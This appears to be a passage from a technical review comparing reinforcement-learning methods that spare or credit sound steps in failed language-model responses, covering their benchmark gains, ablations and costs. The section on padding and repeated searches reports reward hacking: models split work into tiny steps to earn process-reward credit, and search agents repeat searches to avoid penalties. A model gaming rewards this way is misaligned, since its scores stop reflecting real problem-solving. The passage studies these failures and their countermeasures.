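The opening gets a reward on hard questions and still gets a penalty on easy ones, though a much smaller one than under Dr. GRPO. If all eight responses in an evenly split group have an identical opening, the method gives it a net weight of +1.33, whereas Dr. GRPO's rewards and penalties would cancel.

Liu and colleagues trained three models on MATH problems and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses to each question. Dropping the division by the standard deviation improves ordinary GRPO a little by itself, so the middle column is the fairer baseline.

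| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Credit for the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

Against that baseline, the gains are 1.4, 1.0 and 1.5 points. The gain for Qwen3-4B-Base is spread over most of the benchmarks. Three quarters of the gain for Qwen3-8B-Base comes from one contest, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 12.9%.

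The models also solved more questions when they had many attempts. On AIME 2024 and 2025 together, pass@1 was 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and pass@128 was 2.5 to 6.6 points higher. The two contests have 60 questions in total, so the largest gain is about four questions. Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower than it did with GRPO when it had 8 or 16 attempts. Unlike credit for good openings, training directly for pass@k lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on a single attempt, though its score with 128 attempts was similar.

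In one ablation, Liu and colleagues set any remaining penalty on the protected opening to zero. The average fell from 35.4 to 34.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 38.0 to 37.2 for Qwen3-8B-Base, so some penalty on sound openings was better than none for these two base models. The average rose from 44.0 to 44.8 for Qwen3-4B, which was already instruction-tuned. Liu and colleagues suggest that this stronger model writes better openings, which deserve more protection. The main results table uses the better setting for each model.

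The gains also depend on not dividing by the standard deviation. With that division, Qwen3-8B-Base reached at most 35.9, less than ordinary GRPO's 36.6. When all the responses in a group have similar totals, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it makes the weights very large.

### Searches that find useful documents

In the search agents trained by Wu and colleagues, the successful responses supply the information about which steps to spare. Let c be the share of a search's documents that a successful response to the same question also retrieved. If the original weight is negative, the new weight is:

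new weight = original weight × (1 − c)

Each search returns three documents, so c is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If a search has a weight of −0.9, that weight stays the same when none of its documents match, shrinks to −0.3 when two match, and becomes 0 when all three match. The reasoning that led to the search gets the same reduction, but the final answer keeps its full penalty.

The complete method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average word-overlap score (F1) on seven question-answering benchmarks from 49.15 to 56.70. Nearly half of that gain came from moving the unstable opening tag into the input. Weaker penalties on useful searches then raised the score from 52.63 to 56.25, and balancing rewards and penalties on the final answer added the last 0.45. With the weaker penalties, the agent also made more valid searches.

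The best competing method, which added a training term to discourage drops in the likelihood of good responses, scored 54.70. Four other methods gave separate credit to individual searches or turns and scored between 47.8 and 52.5, so using information about steps doesn't guarantee a good result.

Wu and colleagues also ran a control that halved the penalty on every search, whether or not its documents matched. It averaged 55.1, compared with 56.7 for the version that selected which searches to spare. The selective version did better on all seven benchmarks, most of which have thousands of questions. So it matters which searches training spares, but reducing the penalty on all of them gives much of the benefit.

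The two versions aren't exactly matched. Under ordinary GRPO, about 44% of penalized searches had qualified for full exemption, and others would get partial reductions, so the selective version may have removed more total penalty than halving did. Each version was also trained only once.

A further test replaced the document comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the scorer of the searches. The average was practically the same, at 56.74. Wu and colleagues suggest that training works despite small errors in the scores, as long as better searches tend to score higher.

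On two smaller models, the complete method raised the average from 49.64 to 52.26 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 44.75 to 51.34 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These results don't separate the effect of weaker search penalties from the effects of the other two changes, and ordinary GRPO had collapsed on both models.

### Shared openings counted once

Sullivan and Koller's proposed reweighting, which counts a shared opening only once, can be applied without knowing which steps are sound. It weakens rewards on good openings as much as it weakens penalties on bad-looking ones.

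After the tree task, Sullivan and Koller trained two larger models on mathematics, with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Model | Drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | Reweighted GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
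| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | No | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The largest gain, 7.4 points, is partly due to a weak baseline, since ordinary GRPO had left that model worse than before training. In the second row, correct answers to three more AIME questions and two more AMC questions account for 3 of the 3.5 points gained, while accuracy on the much larger MATH-500 test fell from 86.6% to 83.4%. The reported error on each AIME score for this model is about 9 points.

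These results suggest that GRPO can give shared openings too much weight. They provide little evidence about penalties on sound steps in particular, because the method treats sound and unsound openings alike.

### Graded failures and replaced mistakes

Two other methods use the first error without changing the weights of individual steps inside GRPO. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, grade each failed response by how far it gets before going wrong. Their method, SGPO, asks a large language model to compare the response with a reference solution and find the first error. It repeats the judgment several times and takes a majority vote. If s is the share of steps before the error, the reward for a failed response is:

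reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s − γ)))

With the published settings, β = 0.5 and γ = 10, a failed response receives a reward between 0.007 and 0.011, while a successful one still receives 1. These small differences among failures hardly matter in a group that also contains successes. When every response fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the differences up to the usual size of advantages, so the model can learn from a group that GRPO would otherwise skip.

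But SGPO still gives every token of a response the same weight, so it favors the better failures but still penalizes the sound steps in the worse ones. If half of the failures in such a group are 80% sound and the other half are 40% sound, every token in the first half gets +1, including the mistakes, and every token in the second half gets −1, including the sound steps.

Chen and colleagues tested SGPO on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It improved the average score across nine reasoning benchmarks, though not the score on every benchmark. When Liu and colleagues reran an earlier version of SGPO on smaller models, it scored below GRPO for Qwen3-4B-Base (32.4 against 33.7) and Qwen3-8B-Base (35.0 against 36.6), and slightly above it for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B (43.1 against 42.9).

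Yang and colleagues' method, InT, replaces the mistake before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. It fine-tunes the model on its sound openings followed by the corrected steps, which raises the probability of both.

Of 4,048 problems in the final training set, 1,076 had at least one successful continuation after the correction. After both stages of training, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, was nearly 14% higher than the original 4-billion-parameter model's. That gain includes any improvement reinforcement learning would have produced alone, so it can't be compared directly with the gains of the other methods.

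### The methods compared

The table lists gains in points on each method's own benchmarks. Unless otherwise noted, each gain is relative to the same training without the method.

| Method | Source of step information | Extra cost | Models | Gain | Test of the choice of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Similarity to successful responses | About 4% of training time | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | 0.8 to 2.4 | Weakening all penalties scored 1.9 lower; random tokens tested only for likelihood |
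| Liu and colleagues | Process reward model with 7 billion parameters | About 10% more time per step | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | 1.0 to 1.5 | No test with randomly chosen openings |
| Wu and colleagues | Documents found by successful responses | Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6 from weaker search penalties | Halving all search penalties scored 1.6 lower |
| Sullivan and Koller | None; counts shared openings | About 10 seconds per run | Qwen 1.5 billion, Llama 1 billion | −0.2 to 7.4 | Doesn't choose sound steps |
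| Chen and colleagues | Large language model with a reference solution | Repeated calls to the judge | 7 to 32 billion | Higher average, uneven across benchmarks | Several weaker judges also beat GRPO |
| Yang and colleagues | The model itself with a reference solution | Writing corrections, then fine-tuning | Qwen3, 4 billion | Nearly 14% over the original model | Omitting the sound opening from fine-tuning solved fewer problems |

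### What causes the gains?

Part of the gain may come from penalizing failures less overall, regardless of which steps are spared. In the search experiments, halving every penalty worked nearly as well as sparing the useful searches. In the mathematics experiments, however, weakening all penalties did slightly worse than leaving them unchanged. This difference would make sense if excessive penalties threaten to collapse training for search agents, while the mathematics runs are more stable.

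Deng and colleagues' random-token test doesn't settle the question for mathematics. It measured only the likelihood of correct responses, which can rise without benchmark scores improving, and they didn't train models to completion with random tokens spared.

Outside knowledge is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues' process reward model, at 7 billion parameters, is larger than two of the three models they trained, and it was trained separately on mathematics. Its scores could give the smaller models information that their own attempts don't contain. But access to such scores isn't enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues mixed the average step score into the reward for the whole response, all three models did worse than with GRPO, by 1.4 to 3.1 points.

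InT benefits more clearly from outside help. Its corrections worked much less well when the model had no reference solution. When a larger Qwen3 model wrote the corrections with access to the solution, the smaller model solved 101 of the 334 very hard test problems, compared with 80 when it used its own corrections. Chen and colleagues point out that their judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, but it also has a reference solution.

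Yang and colleagues also compared corrections with hints. Of 176 problems that the model had failed 16 times even with a hint, it solved 11 when given a good prefix and the hint, 18 when given a good prefix and a correction, and 25 when given all three. A correction seems to add something that a general hint lacks, although the comparison put hints at a disadvantage because they had already failed on these problems.

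Some methods also learn from more of the data. GRPO skips a question when every response fails, while Liu and colleagues' method still rewards the good openings of those responses. Its gains could come from these extra groups, even if penalizing every step of a failed response does no harm in groups that also contain successes. Crediting openings only in these mixed groups would separate the two effects. Deng and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because both their method and their baseline discard groups in which every response fails. Wu and colleagues' method also changes nothing in such groups, since there is no successful response with documents to match.

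The strongest evidence that sparing useful steps matters is the 1.6-point difference in search. In mathematics, the consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than the size of any single gain. Changes that use no information about steps can improve scores by as much. For example, keeping each question's responses in the same update raised averages by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

### Padding and repeated searches

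Rewarding sound steps lets a model earn reward without solving the problem. One way is to split the work into tiny steps, which Liu and colleagues saw when they rewarded the whole good prefix. In one example, Qwen3-4B-Base used 26 numbered steps on an algebra problem that a model trained with a revised rule solved in four.

Splitting steps raises the reward because the process reward model scores each numbered step as a whole. A long step with five correct sentences followed by an error counts as entirely wrong, but if each sentence has its own number, the five correct ones become part of the good prefix and receive credit.

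The remedy withholds credit from a stretch before the first error that has as many tokens as the question, so most of the tiny steps near the error earn nothing extra. With this change, the number of steps stayed stable and the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4 to 35.4. Without it, the method was only 0.4 points better than GRPO without the division. Withholding credit from a fixed 200 tokens worked less well, with an average of 34.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the question is unlikely to be the best choice everywhere.

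The amount of credit also matters. The average was almost the same with α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but fell to 33.0 at 0.9, below ordinary GRPO. At 0.9, a sound opening receives nearly as much reward as a complete solution, so finishing correctly adds little reward.

SGPO's score has a similar weakness. A response with two sound steps out of five scores 40%. If the model splits those two steps into six without changing the reasoning, six of nine steps are sound and the score rises to 67%. A judge with a reference solution locates the error more reliably, but the model still has an incentive to split steps.

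A model gains less by exploiting methods that only weaken penalties, because the best a step in a failed response can get is a weight of zero. But a search agent could still avoid penalties by repeating a search that had already found useful documents. Wu and colleagues therefore restore the full penalty if the reasoning before a search is more than 50% similar to earlier reasoning, or if more than one of the documents the search returns appeared in an earlier search. This rule can also fully penalize a legitimate second search that returns some of the same pages.

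### Cost and model size

Most of these methods add too little computing time to account for their gains. Deng and colleagues' token scores took 22 of the 522 seconds in an average training step. Liu and colleagues' method made each training step about 10% longer, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed above GRPO's throughout training, so training GRPO for 10% longer would probably not have closed the gap on that test. Sullivan and Koller's reweighted models reached a higher peak on 125 validation questions than GRPO did, in less than half as many training steps.

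Methods that use more compute to evaluate steps have been less worthwhile. Scoring searches with DeepSeek-V3.2 lengthened each training step from 809 to 1,351 seconds and tripled the number of processors, with no real improvement. Sampling new continuations from each step is the most direct way to measure its value, but a small model trained this way did far worse than with GRPO when both methods generated the same number of tokens.

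There is little evidence on larger models. SGPO was tested on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but all the other results here come from models of 8 billion or fewer. Chen and colleagues found SGPO most useful in the early and middle stages of training, when groups often contain no successful response. A stronger model produces fewer such groups on the same questions, but developers can give it harder ones. On the olympiad-level problems that Yang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, more than 80% of groups had no successful response at the start.
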